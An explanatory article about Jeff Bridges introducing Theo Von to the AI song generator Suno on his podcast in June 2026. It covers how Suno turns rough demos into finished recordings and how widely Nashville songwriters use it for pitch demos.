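# Jeff Bridges, Theo Von and making music with Suno

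## What did Jeff Bridges show Theo Von?

In late June 2026, the American actor and musician Jeff Bridges appeared on *This Past Weekend*, the comedian Theo Von's podcast, and introduced Von to Suno, a commercial AI program that generates complete songs with vocals and instruments. Bridges called AI "very frightening". He then played a song he had made with Suno and said that musicians in Nashville were using the program instead of paying for studio time. Von wondered whether music made that way has as much value. Quotations from the conversation come from *Jeff Bridges Introduces Theo Von to Making AI Music With Suno* (Kaloi, 2026), published on the entertainment site TheWrap on June 27.

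### The guest and the host

Most people know Bridges, who was 76 at the time, from films such as *The Big Lebowski*, but he has also made music for about fifty years. He combined the two in *Crazy Heart*, where he plays an alcoholic country singer. The role won him the Academy Award for Best Actor, and Apple's *Jeff Bridges* credits him with seven nominations. He had put the film off for years. In Louisville Public Media's radio interview *Jeff Bridges*, he recalled that he loved the script the director, Scott Cooper, sent him, but it had no songs. Then he ran into T Bone Burnett, a longtime friend and producer according to Spin, on the street. Burnett offered to do the music if Bridges would do the part. The notes to an earlier interview, Metacast's *Jeff Bridges* (2019), describe the role as a return to his teenage dream of making music.

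Apple counts three albums by Bridges. *Jeff Bridges* (2011) reached No. 5 on the Top Rock Albums chart, and *Sleeping Tapes* (2015) is spoken word and ambient sound, with music by the producer Keefus Ciancia. In 2024 he discussed five volumes of *Emergent Behavior* on Conan O'Brien's podcast. Earwolf's *Jeff Bridges* (2024) also lists them as albums, so Apple's count of three is probably too low. His band, the Abiders, has often played songs by his lifelong friend John Goodwin.

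The oldest record is the most relevant to Suno. In 1977 Bridges and a friend, Steve Bame, held Wednesday night jam sessions where nobody could bring in anything already written. Bridges would then go home and write songs from whatever came up. The tapes sat around for decades. He told Louisville Public Media that he hadn't known it was an album and thought of it as a "rough thing, filled with clams" (wrong notes). Ciancia took the tapes to the label Light in the Attic, which released them as *Slow Magic, 1977–1978*. Bridges was promoting it as a new archival release in Talkhouse's *Transmissions* (2025). A program that turns rough recordings into finished ones has an obvious appeal for someone with a history of setting rough recordings aside. It may also matter that he doesn't think of songwriting as labour to take credit for. He told Louisville Public Media that the task is to "get out of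 the way and let this thing come ...".

Von is a comedian whose podcast was among those Donald Trump appeared on during the 2024 campaign. Salvati's *This Past Weekend with Theo Von*, part of a series on those appearances, counts fourteen podcasts and video streams, with a total of 90.9 million views on YouTube and other video platforms. Listeners send mail to Von's show at a post office box in Nashville.

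The Bridges episode is probably number 665. That figure comes from Audible's *Biography Flash Theo Von Interviews Jeff Bridges and Sparks Data Center Debate*, a weekly digest that cites the episode's YouTube title but reads as though software wrote it. The number fits the sequence, since Audible dates episode 646 to March 14, and nineteen more by late June is a little over one a week. An advertisement in the episode notes promotes a Netflix film for June 26, and Kaloi's article followed on June 27, so the episode probably came out shortly before then.

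### Suno and the prompt

Suno is a generative AI program, like those that produce text and pictures. The user supplies a prompt, which can be text, lyrics or audio, and gets back a song. Clayton (2026) writes in *AI-generated music rocks the music industry* that a simple prompt is enough for any kind of music a person can imagine. That is generous, but the range is wide. In GZERO Media's *A legal battle awaits AI songwriters*, an early user describes asking for a song in the style of Midwestern emo, a plaintive kind of rock, about writing a newsletter for friends while a dog barks. Suno captured the genre well, including the whine in the voice. The lyrics fitted the request but didn't make much sense. That was an older version of Suno, so the weak lyrics are poor evidence about the version Bridges used in 2026.

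Suno sells its product more as something to do than something to listen to. In *Suno’s Mikey Shulman*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Suno's founder and chief executive explains why the company is closer to gaming than to Spotify. According to the accompanying notes, 90% of daily users make something. Investors like the idea. According to *AI Music Company Suno’s New “Incubator” Program is Especially Evil* (2026), from Saving Country Music, a site critical of the company, Suno had recently announced $400 million in funding at a valuation of $5.4 billion when Bridges sat down with Von.

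### The exchange, in order

Bridges began by telling Von that AI is "very frightening" but also "an amalgamation of all our wisdom, our soul, our things". He added that he might put something on in a moment to show "what we did".

"Amalgamation" is a loose but not bad description of where such a program comes from. An AI model learns patterns from its training data, which includes many recordings made by people. Its developers don't write rules for what a country ballad sounds like. The word "our" needs more care, since it suggests that everyone contributed willingly. Three days before Kaloi's article, Piner (2026) reported in *Nashville Musician Adam Paddock Says AI Companies Used His Music Without Consent* that Paddock had discovered AI companies using dozens of his songs without asking him. Warner Music Group had also sued Suno over copyright before the two signed a licensing agreement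 in 2025.

Bridges next asked whether Von had ever used Suno. Von hadn't, so Bridges explained that you can put in your demos, with your own melody and singing, and Suno will "orchestrate it and put on a vocal".

A demo is a rough recording that lets someone else, such as a publisher, a record label, a singer or the musicians who will play on the final version, hear what a song could become. It only has to be clear enough to get the idea across. Parkinson's disease has largely taken away the London songwriter Samuel Smith's ability to play the guitar (Fortune, 2026). He used AI music generators to make demo arrangements for an instrumental piece on his second album, and the musicians who recorded the piece worked from those. A demo can also both sell a song and guide its recording. In *Suno Demos*, Lefsetz (2026) passes on a studio story in which the country singer Kenny Chesney pulls up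 a demo, says he wants to record the song, and asks for the sound of one instrument on it to be copied exactly.

Bridges described a musician who has already written and sung a song and uses the program to add a band and a different singer. The newsletter writer typed one sentence, and the program produced the words, the tune and the performance. People call both "AI music", but someone who objects to the newsletter writer's use may not object to the musician's, or may object to it for a separate reason, such as the loss of work for the people who used to play on demos.

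Then Bridges played a song he had put together using Suno.

Copyright law's distinction between a composition and a sound recording helps describe what Von was listening to. A composition is the song itself, its melody and words, while a sound recording is one particular recorded performance of it. US law gives each its own copyright, and they often have different owners. In the same radio interview, Bridges remembered working on the 2003 film *Masked and Anonymous* with Bob Dylan, who knocked on his trailer door and asked if he wanted to pick. One of the songs Bridges played was Dylan's version of "You Belong to Me". Many singers have recorded that standard, so the one composition has many sound recordings, including Dylan's.

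If Bridges uploaded a demo with his own tune and words, the composition started with him (or with whichever friend wrote it), and Suno generated the sound recording, including the instruments and vocals. If he typed in a description instead, Suno generated the composition as well. Kaloi writes only that Bridges had "put together" the song using Suno, which fits either method. The uploaded demo is the better guess because Bridges had just described that method to Von.

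After the song, Bridges said that "all the guys in Nashville" were now using Suno. He said they would once have gone into the studio and paid, "you know, $10,000", but could now "do this for nothing, man".

Von asked whether Bridges thought that held as much value, and then, before Bridges could reply, whether it even mattered. It's a good question because it leaves open what kind of value he meant. It could be what a listener gets from the song, what a buyer would pay for it, or what it meant to whoever made it, and a song can have one of these without the others. Bridges didn't pick one. "That's the thing, it's changing," he said, and then that everything was changing. He conceded that the value of music was changing but didn't say whether it was going up or down.

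### What the account leaves open

Bridges probably played Von a finished song rather than generating one on air. Kaloi's introduction could suggest a live demonstration, since it says he showed exactly how a song can be "hatched in its entirety", but the details that follow describe him explaining the method and playing something he had already made. The remark about firing "something else" up in a second could just as well mean playing a file as running the program live, and "to display what we did" is in the past tense. The difference affects how much the demonstration can prove. A live run would have let Von hear the rough and finished versions next to each other, and Bridges could not have discarded bad attempts first, as he could with a finished song.

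Kaloi doesn't give the song's title or say who "we" refers to. It could mean Bridges and a collaborator such as Goodwin or Ciancia, or Bridges and the program, or he could have been using the word loosely. Kaloi also doesn't say how many versions he went through or whether anyone worked on the result afterwards. These details would help show how much of the song was his.

Bridges appears to begin his explanation by saying there is "a drug element to all of this". This could mean that making songs this way is habit-forming, but he may have said "drag", as in dragging a file into a window. That would better fit the rest of the sentence, which is about putting your demos in. "Drag" is only a guess, but the wording is too uncertain to support an argument about addiction.

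### Was anyone paying for this?

A film star telling a large audience that Suno replaces a $10,000 expense "for nothing" sounds a bit like an advertisement, so it is reasonable to ask who paid for the episode. The occasion for the interview was Bridges's new movie, *Minions & Monsters*, which Apple lists for release on July 1. The episode notes introduce him with the movie and list spirituality, staying creative and love as topics, but they don't mention Suno. The named sponsors are Celsius, Perplexity AI, Prize Picks, Moonpay, Tecovas, the Netflix film *Little Brother* and BetterHelp. An AI company therefore did help fund the episode, but Perplexity's business is search, not music.

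The sponsor list doesn't settle whether Bridges has any tie to Suno, because it covers only who bought advertising on Von's show. It would not normally include a guest's own arrangements, such as an investment, a paid endorsement or a free account. Nothing in Kaloi's report points to such an arrangement, and Bridges opened by calling the technology frightening, which paid endorsers rarely do. The simplest explanation is that he had been playing with the program and wanted to show it to somebody.

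### The claims to test

Bridges was chatting enthusiastically, and he spoke honestly but not carefully. He still made factual claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. Suno takes a rough demo, orchestrates it and adds a vocal. This is a claim about software, and the easiest to check. The catch is in "orchestrate": a program could keep the writer's melody and build around it, or it could drift off into a different song.
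2. All the guys in Nashville are using it. Taken literally, one stubborn guitarist is enough to refute it. Taken as talk, it means something like "most of the working songwriters I hear about", and then the answer depends on who the guys are and what they use it for.
3. It replaces a studio session that costs $10,000, and does so for nothing. The price of a session is one matter. Whether a file from Suno does the job the session did is another, and so is what happens to the players and engineers who used to share that money.
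4. AI is an amalgamation of "our" wisdom and soul. If that is right, it matters whose recordings went in, whether they agreed to it, and who owns what comes out.

Von's question about value can't be tested as simply, but there is evidence on how listeners and buyers respond to music when they learn how it was made. Bridges began with the word "frightening," which Kaloi quotes him saying twice before he played the song.

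## How does Suno turn a rough demo into a finished recording?

Bridges described the software correctly. A user can upload a rough recording of a voice and a guitar, and Suno will return a song with a full band and a new singer. But the word "orchestrate" is slightly misleading, because an orchestrator writes parts for other people to play around a tune, while Suno usually generates a whole new recording with the demo as its guide. The new recording can keep the tune and the words more or less intact even if it contains none of the original performance.

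### From a voice memo to a song

Many demos start as voice memos on a phone. iPhone users can share a memo straight to Suno, which attaches it to the song creation form, according to Suno's *What's New*. Other users press a button beside "Create" and either record something or pick a file. Suno's *How to Use* page on audio uploads lists limits of 60 seconds for free accounts and eight minutes for paid ones. *Start making music for free*, Suno's more recent list of plans, gives limits of eight minutes for free accounts and 30 minutes for paid ones. Suno also screens uploads with content identification technology from Audible Magic, a partnership it announced in *Ensuring Content Integrity*.

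The user then chooses what Suno should do with the recording. "Extend" carries on from the recording, so the demo becomes the opening of the song. "Cover" remakes it in another style and keeps the melody. Uploading began as something closer to Extend. When Suno introduced the feature for paying users, Shulman (2024), in *Audio Inputs*, wrote about people supplying their own introductions to Suno songs. (Mikey Shulman is Suno's chief executive.)

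Bridges was describing something more like a Cover. To make one, according to Suno's *What is a Cover?*, a user finds the recording in the library, chooses "Cover Song" from its menu, types in a new style and presses "Create". *Introducing Covers* explains that Suno carries the lyrics over automatically, and the user can change them. Paying subscribers can also add a new vocal or a new instrumental backing to an existing song, which sounds closer to what an orchestrator does.

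The style can be as short as one word. Jack Tempchin, who wrote "Peaceful Easy Feeling", told Lefsetz how he made the album *Magic Mirror* with Suno. He sang into the app, mostly without an instrument, and often left the style blank to see what came back. For one song he typed only "swing" and got a big band arrangement like Frank Sinatra's. For another he asked for sixties acid rock with wah-wah guitar, and sang the guitar parts himself. Tempchin writes his songs without Suno, so he fits the user Bridges had in mind, someone who already has a song and wants to hear it played.

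Each request produces two songs, according to Suno's *v6 FAQ*. *Suno Guide* (Crosley, 2026), an independent manual, estimates that the first result took about 30 seconds on the versions available in June. The user keeps one of the songs, or rejects both and tries again.

### The version Bridges used is gone

When Bridges spoke to Von, Suno's best model was v5.5, released in March 2026 for paying subscribers. Free accounts used an older model, v4.5-all. In September Suno retired all its earlier models and moved everyone to the v6 family. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) presents v6 as the reliable choice for people who know what they want and v6-wild as a less predictable one for people looking for ideas. Both require a subscription, while free users get a faster model, v6-mini. All three can generate up to eight minutes at a time. Suno developed them with Warner Music Group and other music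 companies, and *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls them the formal start of Suno's partnership with some big labels.

The main change for someone with a demo is that they no longer need to know about Cover and Extend. They can attach the recording, describe what they want in ordinary language, and let the program choose the method. They can also revise part of the result. Suno's examples include giving the chorus to a gospel choir and replacing the word "love" with "light" without changing the rest of the song.

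If these features work as Suno describes, they give users much more control than Bridges had. But the descriptions are the company's own, and Crosley, who generated thousands of tracks on the earlier versions, is careful not to present anything in the guide as a test of v6. The song Bridges played is therefore weak evidence of what Suno does today.

Suno subscribers used to be able to download as many songs as they liked. Since September 3, the two cheaper paid plans have been limited to 20 and 60 song downloads a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Twenty is probably plenty for a songwriter who sends out a few demos, but the caps matter more to people who make hundreds of songs.

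### Turning sound into tokens

Suno has not disclosed v6's architecture. The best account of its approach comes from Shulman's interview with Sequoia Capital. In it he calls the ability to use your own voice the company's latest big feature, which arrived with v5.5. The interview therefore probably dates from the spring of 2026, and he was probably describing the software Bridges had. He left out most of the engineering, but published research on similar models shows how such a system can work.

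Shulman explained how Suno handles a typed request for a nineties hip-hop track about a road trip. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, write the lyrics and expand "nineties hip-hop" into more detailed style cues. A separate music model then generates the audio from the lyrics and cues. A songwriter with finished lyrics can go straight to the music model.

The sound is the difficult part. A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the position of the sound wave at one instant. Suno works with 48,000 samples a second. A model could in principle learn to predict each sample from the ones before it, but a single sample carries almost no information about whether a chorus is coming. Shulman and his co-founders at first calculated that good music would take perhaps a hundred times more computing power than was practical. They started a company to analyse audio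 instead, then switched to generating music when they found a way to compress audio very efficiently.

MusicGen, which Copet and colleagues at Meta described in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), is old now but shows the arithmetic clearly. It uses audio sampled 32,000 times a second. A compression network divides each second into 50 time steps and describes each step with four audio tokens. Every token is a number that picks out one of 2,048 patterns the network has learned. The first gives a rough approximation of the sound, and each of the others corrects some of the error that remains. For a three-minute song, which lasts 180 seconds:

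- Raw samples: 180 × 32,000 = 5,760,000
- Audio tokens: 180 × 50 × 4 = 36,000

The token sequence is 160 times shorter, but it holds very little information about the sound. Picking one of 2,048 patterns takes 11 bits, and a second of music takes 200 picks, or 2,200 bits. An ordinary MP3 file uses 128,000 or more per second. The network that turns tokens back into sound therefore has to fill in a lot of plausible detail.

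The music model itself works only on the tokens. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next token in a real recording, and the training process adjusts the model to make the right answer more likely. If the tokens are x₁ to x_T and the prompt is c, the model gives the probability of a whole song as a product:

P(x₁, …, x_T | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}, c)

The program makes a new song by drawing one token at random, favouring the likelier ones, adding it to the sequence and repeating. A decoder then converts the finished sequence into a sound wave. Because the draws are random, one demo can produce two different songs. MusicGen also predicts four tokens at once, staggered so that each correction comes after the approximation it corrects. This reduces the three-minute song to roughly 9,000 rounds of prediction.

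The c in the formula represents the user's input. The program turns the style description, the lyrics and any uploaded audio into numbers that it uses in every prediction, a process engineers call conditioning. For example, asking for "swing" makes some tokens more likely and others less likely throughout the song.

MusicGen was trained on 30-second excerpts and couldn't sing convincingly. Newer published models are much closer to what Suno sells. YuE, an open model that Yuan and colleagues released in 2025, generates up to five minutes of music with vocals from lyrics. It predicts separate tokens for the voice and the accompaniment, because a model can easily lose the words in a dense mix. Suno seems to take the opposite approach, since Shulman said its models treat everything as sound, with no built-in distinction between vocals and instruments.

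### Why leave out music theory?

A program could instead write notes, as in sheet music, choosing a pitch, length and instrument for other software to play. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that this would have been a trap. A model built around the twelve tones of the Western octave would never produce any others, and a fixed list of 200 instruments would limit it in the same way.

He overstates it a little, since note-based formats such as MIDI, the standard way for electronic instruments to exchange notes, can bend a pitch. But the basic point is right, and country music is a good example. A pedal steel guitar slides between notes, and so do most country singers. Much of what makes a performance sound like a person is hard to write down as notes, and a model trained on recordings can pick it up without anyone having to describe it. (Shulman called music "just a sound wave", but his models still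 depend on compressing it.)

The drawback is that the finished song has no underlying score, so a songwriter who likes everything except the bass line has no separate bass part to correct. Suno has to estimate one from the finished mix, a process called stem separation. Its most detailed version offers a list of nearly 100 instruments to extract. The company has also been adding ways to work with notes outside the model. Studio 2.0, its editing program for subscribers on the more expensive plans, arrived in August 2026 and lets people record and edit MIDI.

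Musicians can't always reproduce what they hear in a Suno demo. Kenny Chesney's guitarist, Kenny Greenberg, had to tell him that Suno had made the demo and that the instrument he wanted copied didn't exist. Greenberg told Lefsetz that the sound was something like a blend of a guitar and a keyboard, and that he could get close to it but not match it. A model that only learns which sounds are likely isn't limited to what one person can play on one instrument.

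### Why build the song in order?

Suno's other big choice was to use an autoregressive model, which generates a sequence piece by piece. The main alternative, a diffusion model, starts with noise across the whole clip and removes it in small steps, refining all parts of the clip at the same time.

According to Shulman, most early music generators produced clean audio, but only for 10 or 12 seconds. Suno wanted songs of three minutes or more with a story in them, and accepted worse sound to make them. For a long time, he admitted, anybody could recognise a Suno song within a second because it sounded so bad. Generating audio in order suits a long song because a second chorus can draw on the first. It also suits Extend because the program can put the demo's tokens at the start of the sequence and keep predicting.

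An autoregressive model also can't go back and fix the first verse after a problem turns up in the third, and generating tokens one at a time is slow. Suno reduces the delay by keeping its models fairly small. Shulman says that larger models help less in music than in language, because music has no right answers to score against.

For a demo, this was the right tradeoff. A singer deciding whether to record a song needs to hear how the verse leads into the chorus, and can tolerate some roughness in the sound. Some of that roughness remained in March 2026, when Kristin Robinson, who covers AI for *Billboard*, described a slight scratchiness as the main giveaway that a song is AI-generated in Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026). The scratchiness could come from compression as easily as from autoregression.

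The trade-off between speed and coherence is also less stark than it was. ACE-Step, a diffusion model that Gong and colleagues published in 2025, generates up to four minutes of music in 20 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor. Its developers still see much the same trade-off in other systems, where models like YuE follow lyrics well but run slowly, and other diffusion models run faster but often lose coherence over a whole song.

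A model can't learn what people enjoy from either method, so Suno asks users to rate clips in exchange for free credits. Shulman says it trains its models on what people prefer. He also says the models are very good at country and pop, which he suspects is because those genres are more formulaic. Robinson made the same point about country, citing its simple chords and familiar sequence of verses and choruses. In less formulaic genres, Shulman says, Suno produces a lot of bad music and some that is amazing. So a Nashville songwriter is asking Suno for something close to what it does best. A demo with an odd structure may be harder, and training on popular taste could well make the result more conventional.

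### What is left of the demo?

MusicGen is one published example of how a model with no concept of melody can keep a tune while changing everything else. Its developers added a version that takes a reference recording and measures how strong each of the twelve pitch classes (C, C sharp and so on) is at each moment. When they gave the model all of that information, it tended to reproduce the original recording, so they kept only the strongest pitch class at each moment. The model could then follow the tune without having enough information to copy the performance.

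Suno hasn't said how Cover does this, and its method may well be different, since the company refused to build the twelve-tone scale into its models. But it seems to have run into a similar problem. When it launched Covers, it warned that the feature sometimes returned the original clip with no change of style. Every system of this kind has to keep enough of the demo that the result is still the same song, but not so much that the user just gets the demo back.

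Users can adjust part of that balance themselves. An upload brings up an "Audio Influence" slider, alongside one for how closely to follow the style description and another, "Weirdness", that runs from safe to chaos, according to Suno's *How to Use* page on the sliders. The v6 models also have a "Max Mode", which costs more credits and which Suno recommends for covers that should stay close to the original. A typical Cover divides up roughly like this:

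| Part of the song | What happens to it | How the user can steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | They carry over from the demo | Edit the text, down to a single word |
| Melody | Suno tries to keep it | Audio Influence, Max Mode, more attempts |
| Structure | It roughly follows the demo | Label the verses and choruses, or replace a section |
| Chords and harmony parts | The model fills in whatever the demo leaves open | Play the chords on the demo, or reject bad results |
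| Singer | A generated voice replaces the original | Choose male or female, describe a voice, or supply one |
| Players and their sound | The model invents them | Describe the style, or rebuild parts in Studio |

Anyone who uploads a voice and a guitar has already supplied most of the chords, but Tempchin usually just sang, and the same tune can be harmonized in different ways. A long C fits a C major, F major or A minor chord, and the choice can make the same line sound settled, expectant or sad. If a writer uploads only a voice, Suno chooses the chords, and many musicians would call that part of writing the song. This slightly qualifies Tempchin's statement that Suno does none of the writing.

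Tempchin was also struck that the singing and playing changed mood with the meaning of the lyrics. He thought the program heard what a song was about and became sad or happy in response. A simpler explanation is that sad words and sad-sounding music go together in the recordings a model learns from, so one makes the other more likely. The mood may also have come from his own voice, since he had sung the songs into the app, presumably with feeling, and a Cover could pick up some of that from the audio. To separate the effect of the lyrics from that of his voice, he would have to sing a sad lyric cheerfully and listen to whether the result sounded sad or cheerful.

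Since v5.5, users have been able to replace Suno's default singer with their own voice, so a person who sang the demo can keep their voice in the finished recording. They provide between 15 seconds and four minutes of singing and then read a short phrase aloud so that Suno can check the voice is theirs, according to Suno's *Voices*. Suno then generates a performance in that voice, with timing and phrasing that the person may never have sung. Bridges could probably have done this in June, but he told Von that Suno would "put on a vocal", which sounds more like a new singer.

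### Steering by choosing

Crosley's informal trials on v5.5 and earlier provide the most useful evidence of how much a style description controls. A two-term prompt, "rock" and "energetic", gave ten results that sounded unrelated. A six-term prompt, including garage rock, distorted bass and shouted male vocals, gave ten with a recognisably similar sound, though the melodies and arrangements still varied. With more than about seven terms, the descriptions began to conflict and the results became muddy. These findings are one person's judgement, made without a blind comparison and on models that Suno has since retired. They are consistent with how conditioning works, since each term makes some sounds more likely without determining individual notes.

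Suno can make a song from a single typed sentence, but users who care about the result may try again and listen to a dozen songs before they get one they like. A polished track typically took Crosley 50 to 100 credits. At ten credits for two songs, that would be enough for 10 to 20 versions, though Crosley spent some of the credits on extending and editing.

Fu and colleagues found something similar in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025). They followed nine undergraduates who spent ten weeks of a college course making three original tracks with AI tools and releasing them on Spotify. The students came up with ideas faster and spent less time preparing. The hard part shifted to the middle of the process, when they had to choose among the ideas and judge whether any were good. Nine beginners on one course can't show how professionals work. Someone like Tempchin,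 who arrives with a finished song, has already done much of that choosing, though he still has to decide which arrangement suits it.

Professionals often use Suno for only part of a song. Robinson told Science Friday that a "shocking number" of professional songwriters and producers had told her, mostly off the record, that they now use it in writing sessions. The producer Timbaland compares AI to an assistant. He gives it a beat, asks it to rearrange the drums, and hears something he wouldn't have thought of. Unexpected results are more useful for this than ones that follow the request closely, and v6-wild seems to be meant for the same use.

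The composer Laurie Spiegel, who wrote her own music software in the 1970s and 1980s, told the same programme that typing a prompt and waiting is very different from playing an instrument, where the sound changes with the player's feelings from moment to moment. She thought prompting was more like writing notes on staff paper and getting back something unexpected. Spiegel was talking about written prompts, and she isn't a heavy user of these programs, though she said she wanted to play with them more. A musician who starts with a demo can give the program some of their own playing or singing. Tempchin, for example, sang the wah-wah part he wanted instead of trying to describe it in words.

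## Are all the musicians in Nashville using it?

Not all of them are, and several successful Nashville songwriters and producers avoid Suno. But Bridges was fairly close to the truth about the songwriters who pitch songs to country stars, many of whom were using it to make their demos by the summer of 2026. It's hard to say how many, because no survey published so far covers Nashville and a lot of the people involved would rather not discuss it.

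### How a song reaches a singer

Country stars often record songs that other people wrote. Typically, two or three writers write a song together, make a demo and take it to a publisher. The publisher manages the writers' songs and tries to get singers to record them, in return for a share of the songs' earnings. It sends the demo to record labels and managers, some of whom pass it on to the singer. Even if the singer records, or "cuts", the song, it still needs luck to become a hit.

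Charlie Harding described this route in a December 2025 article for The Verge, which also appears in full on Digitpatrox as *The future of country music is here, and it's AI*. Hundreds of writing sessions take place in Nashville every day. Jon Sherwood, who wrote "Backup Plan" for Bailey Zimmerman and Luke Combs, told Harding that the fastest he had seen a song go from a session to country radio was two years.

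Most songs are eliminated long before that. In RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026), a part-time songwriter describes a pitch night at the Nashville Songwriters Association, where about a hundred people queued to play a song for a publisher and the first fifty got in. The publisher's representative heard 90 seconds of each song and took perhaps half a dozen, which she might later listen to in full.

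About a dozen songs in, a track came on with a superb band and singer but a poor melody and lyrics. A man in the audience muttered that he had recognized it as Suno within about ten seconds. More tracks like it followed. Most of the people there had other jobs, so the evening is better evidence about hopeful amateurs than about professionals. But it shows the pressure on anyone who turns up with a rough recording and has 90 seconds to make an impression.

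Writers use Suno after the writing session and before going to the publisher. They used to book a studio at that point or pay a track maker, known locally as a "track guy". Patrick Irwin, who had moved to Nashville the year before, told Harding about a session where one of his co-writers opened Suno instead. The co-writer uploaded a voice memo of a guitar and a vocal and typed a few words asking for traditional country with a male singer. Thirty seconds later they had two demos with drums, bass, electric guitars and harmonies, which left Irwin both astonished and disturbed.

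Kenny Greenberg, the guitarist who had to tell Kenny Chesney about the Suno demo, has worked in Nashville since the seventies. He told Lefsetz that publishing deals used to be fairly easy to get, and that publishers would pay for a band and demos. He said this is no longer the case, so many people now make their demos with Suno.

### The case that it's everywhere

Trannie Anderson, who has written for Lainey Wilson and Reba McEntire, told Harding that AI was "ubiquitous" in Nashville songwriting, from beginners to "the top dogs". Harding also spoke to a dozen insiders who wouldn't give their names, and concluded that Nashville had become "an AI town". By his account, few professionals had tried these tools at the start of 2024, and use surged in the second half of 2025.

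Maggie Reaves, a songwriter with a publishing deal, had one day to write a song for a major artist. She wrote it and put it through Suno, and her publisher said it was perfect and would go straight to the singer. Another publisher, Eric Olson, encourages writers to use the program. Publishers have also been running old songs from their catalogues through it to look for new angles. The publishers' attitude probably matters more than any one writer's enthusiasm. If they accept Suno demos, a writer who refuses to make them is competing with people who can have a full-band demo of every song by the end of the afternoon.

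People outside Harding's article describe much the same. Michael McFarland, a member of a Cleveland band, said in February 2026 that AI tools had become common in the Nashville songwriting circles he works with, according to WYSU (2026). Anderson and Greenberg are probably the best witnesses, because neither is promoting the software. Anderson doesn't use it, and Greenberg finds some of the demos cheesy and misses the days when publishers paid for real ones, though he expects AI to stay.

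Joe Nichols, who has sung country music for three decades, was blunter. Less than a month after Bridges's appearance, he told the site Taste of Country that singers who deny using AI or Suno are "lying through their teeth" (Piner, 2026, *They're Lying Through Their Teeth*).

Nichols used his own new single as an example. Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools* explains that Brett Warren, Jason Sellers and Lance Miller wrote "Say La V" without AI, then used Suno to make the demo they sent to Nichols and other singers. Nichols sent it back as "too pop", but he kept humming it and eventually recorded a more country version, which came out on July 17. He also puts his own songs into Suno to see whether it turns them into gospel, bluegrass or something else. He says he goes no further than that and doesn't want it "building anything" for him.

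His accusation is weaker than the headline makes it sound. He didn't name any liars, and in the longer quotation he allows that some singers may have a narrower idea of what counts as AI and that others may not know it was involved. Someone who records a song after hearing a Suno demo can truthfully say they have never opened the program. For "Say La V", the writers used Suno, and Nichols heard the result and then made a different recording in a studio. A person could reasonably answer yes or no to whether Nichols used AI on it.

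### Demos in the singer's own voice

Several people told Harding that Dustin Lynch and Jelly Roll were receiving pitch demos sung in AI imitations of their own voices. Lynch's manager, Brad Belanger, confirmed it, while Jelly Roll's representatives wouldn't comment on the record.

The songwriter Niko Moon described the method on a podcast, according to Countrytown's *Niko Moon Confirms AI Is Being Heavily Utilised Amongst Nashville Songwriters*. One of the writers sings the demo, and software then changes the voice to that of Jelly Roll or Morgan Wallen. Moon was passing on something he had "been hearing", although the headline says he confirmed it. Luke Bryan spoke from his own experience in September 2026, when he told the radio hosts Big D & Bubba that outside writers would pitch him songs in an AI version of his voice (Gawley, 2026, *Luke Bryan Denies "Frustrating" Allegation That He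 Uses AI to Write Songs*).

A singer normally has to listen to a stranger's voice and imagine singing the song. Moon thought that hearing themselves instead would help singers make better choices about what to record. Jenna Andrews, who has written for BTS and the country singer Mickey Guyton, described similar demos in American Songwriter's *From Studio to Stage*, but worried that tailoring a song this way could remove its emotional core.

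This is good evidence that AI is common in Nashville, but weaker evidence about Suno, the program Bridges named. Suno requires users to prove that a voice is theirs before it will imitate it, so writers probably use other software to copy a star's voice. Tennessee has a law against unauthorised vocal imitation, which may be another reason people don't like talking about the practice. The evidence also doesn't show that the stars use AI themselves, since Bryan and Lynch didn't need any software to receive these demos.

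### The people who stay away

Harding quotes eight songwriters, producers and publishers by name, and three of them avoid it: Anderson, Sherwood and Ian Fitchuk, who produced Kacey Musgraves's *Golden Hour*. Eight people are too few to estimate a rate for the city. But Harding was arguing that AI had taken over, so he had no obvious reason to look for people who don't use it.

Tammy Rogers, a songwriter and session musician in the bluegrass band The Steeldrivers, told American Songwriter that AI was "not my thing", though she could see how cheaper demos help writers. The singer Riley Green accepts that AI has good uses but said that writing songs is "probably not it", according to Whiskey Riff's *Riley Green Slams The Use Of AI Songwriting* (2025). Green was objecting to AI writing songs, so it's unclear what he would think of a Suno demo of a song that people wrote.

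A.B. Eastwood, a producer and songwriter who divides his time between Nashville and Los Angeles, first saw someone use AI in a session in the autumn of 2025, at about the time Anderson was calling it ubiquitous. Eastwood and his collaborators were only halfway through a song when another producer suggested running it through Suno to hear it as nineties R&B. In Nashville Scene's *Making Room for Home Studios*, Eastwood says it "felt like cheating" because they hadn't yet tried to solve the problem themselves.

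Some musicians want proof that they don't use it. Humanable, a Nashville company, certifies songs as human-made. Its customers sign an affidavit for each song saying that they didn't use generative AI and that, to the best of their knowledge, their co-writers didn't either.

Bryan's denial has the same limit. He was responding to listeners who had decided AI wrote his single "Fish Hunt Golf Drink". According to Gawley, Bryan said no AI went into the songs he wrote himself. He couldn't promise the same about every outside song on his new album, because it had many writers and he didn't know all of them well. If anything, that admission makes his denial more believable. The denial also fits what Nichols said much better than the two headlines suggest, because Bryan can write without AI and still listen to demos made with it and record songs whose history he doesn't know.

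The listeners had little evidence that the song was made with AI. When an interviewer asked the songwriters Chase McGill and Matt Dragstrem how they wrote it, McGill joked that Dragstrem had just opened ChatGPT, and both of them laughed, according to Hollywood Entertainment News' *Is Luke Bryans New Song AI?*. Listeners complained that the song was a caricature of country music, but bad lyrics are poor evidence of AI because people were writing such caricatures long before Suno. Harding describes Suno's lyrics as cloyingly clichéd and adds that many of his Nashville sources thought country radio hits could be too.

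### Soundbreak's alternative

Some songwriters object to Suno's terms more than to the idea of AI. Kevin Griffin, who leads the band Better Than Ezra and writes pop, rock and country songs at his home studio near Nashville, spent a weekend testing Suno after it attracted attention in late 2023. He was alarmed by how compelling the songs were. He also disliked that AI companies were selling subscriptions to models trained on music they hadn't paid for, and he expected record labels to profit while songwriters got very little.

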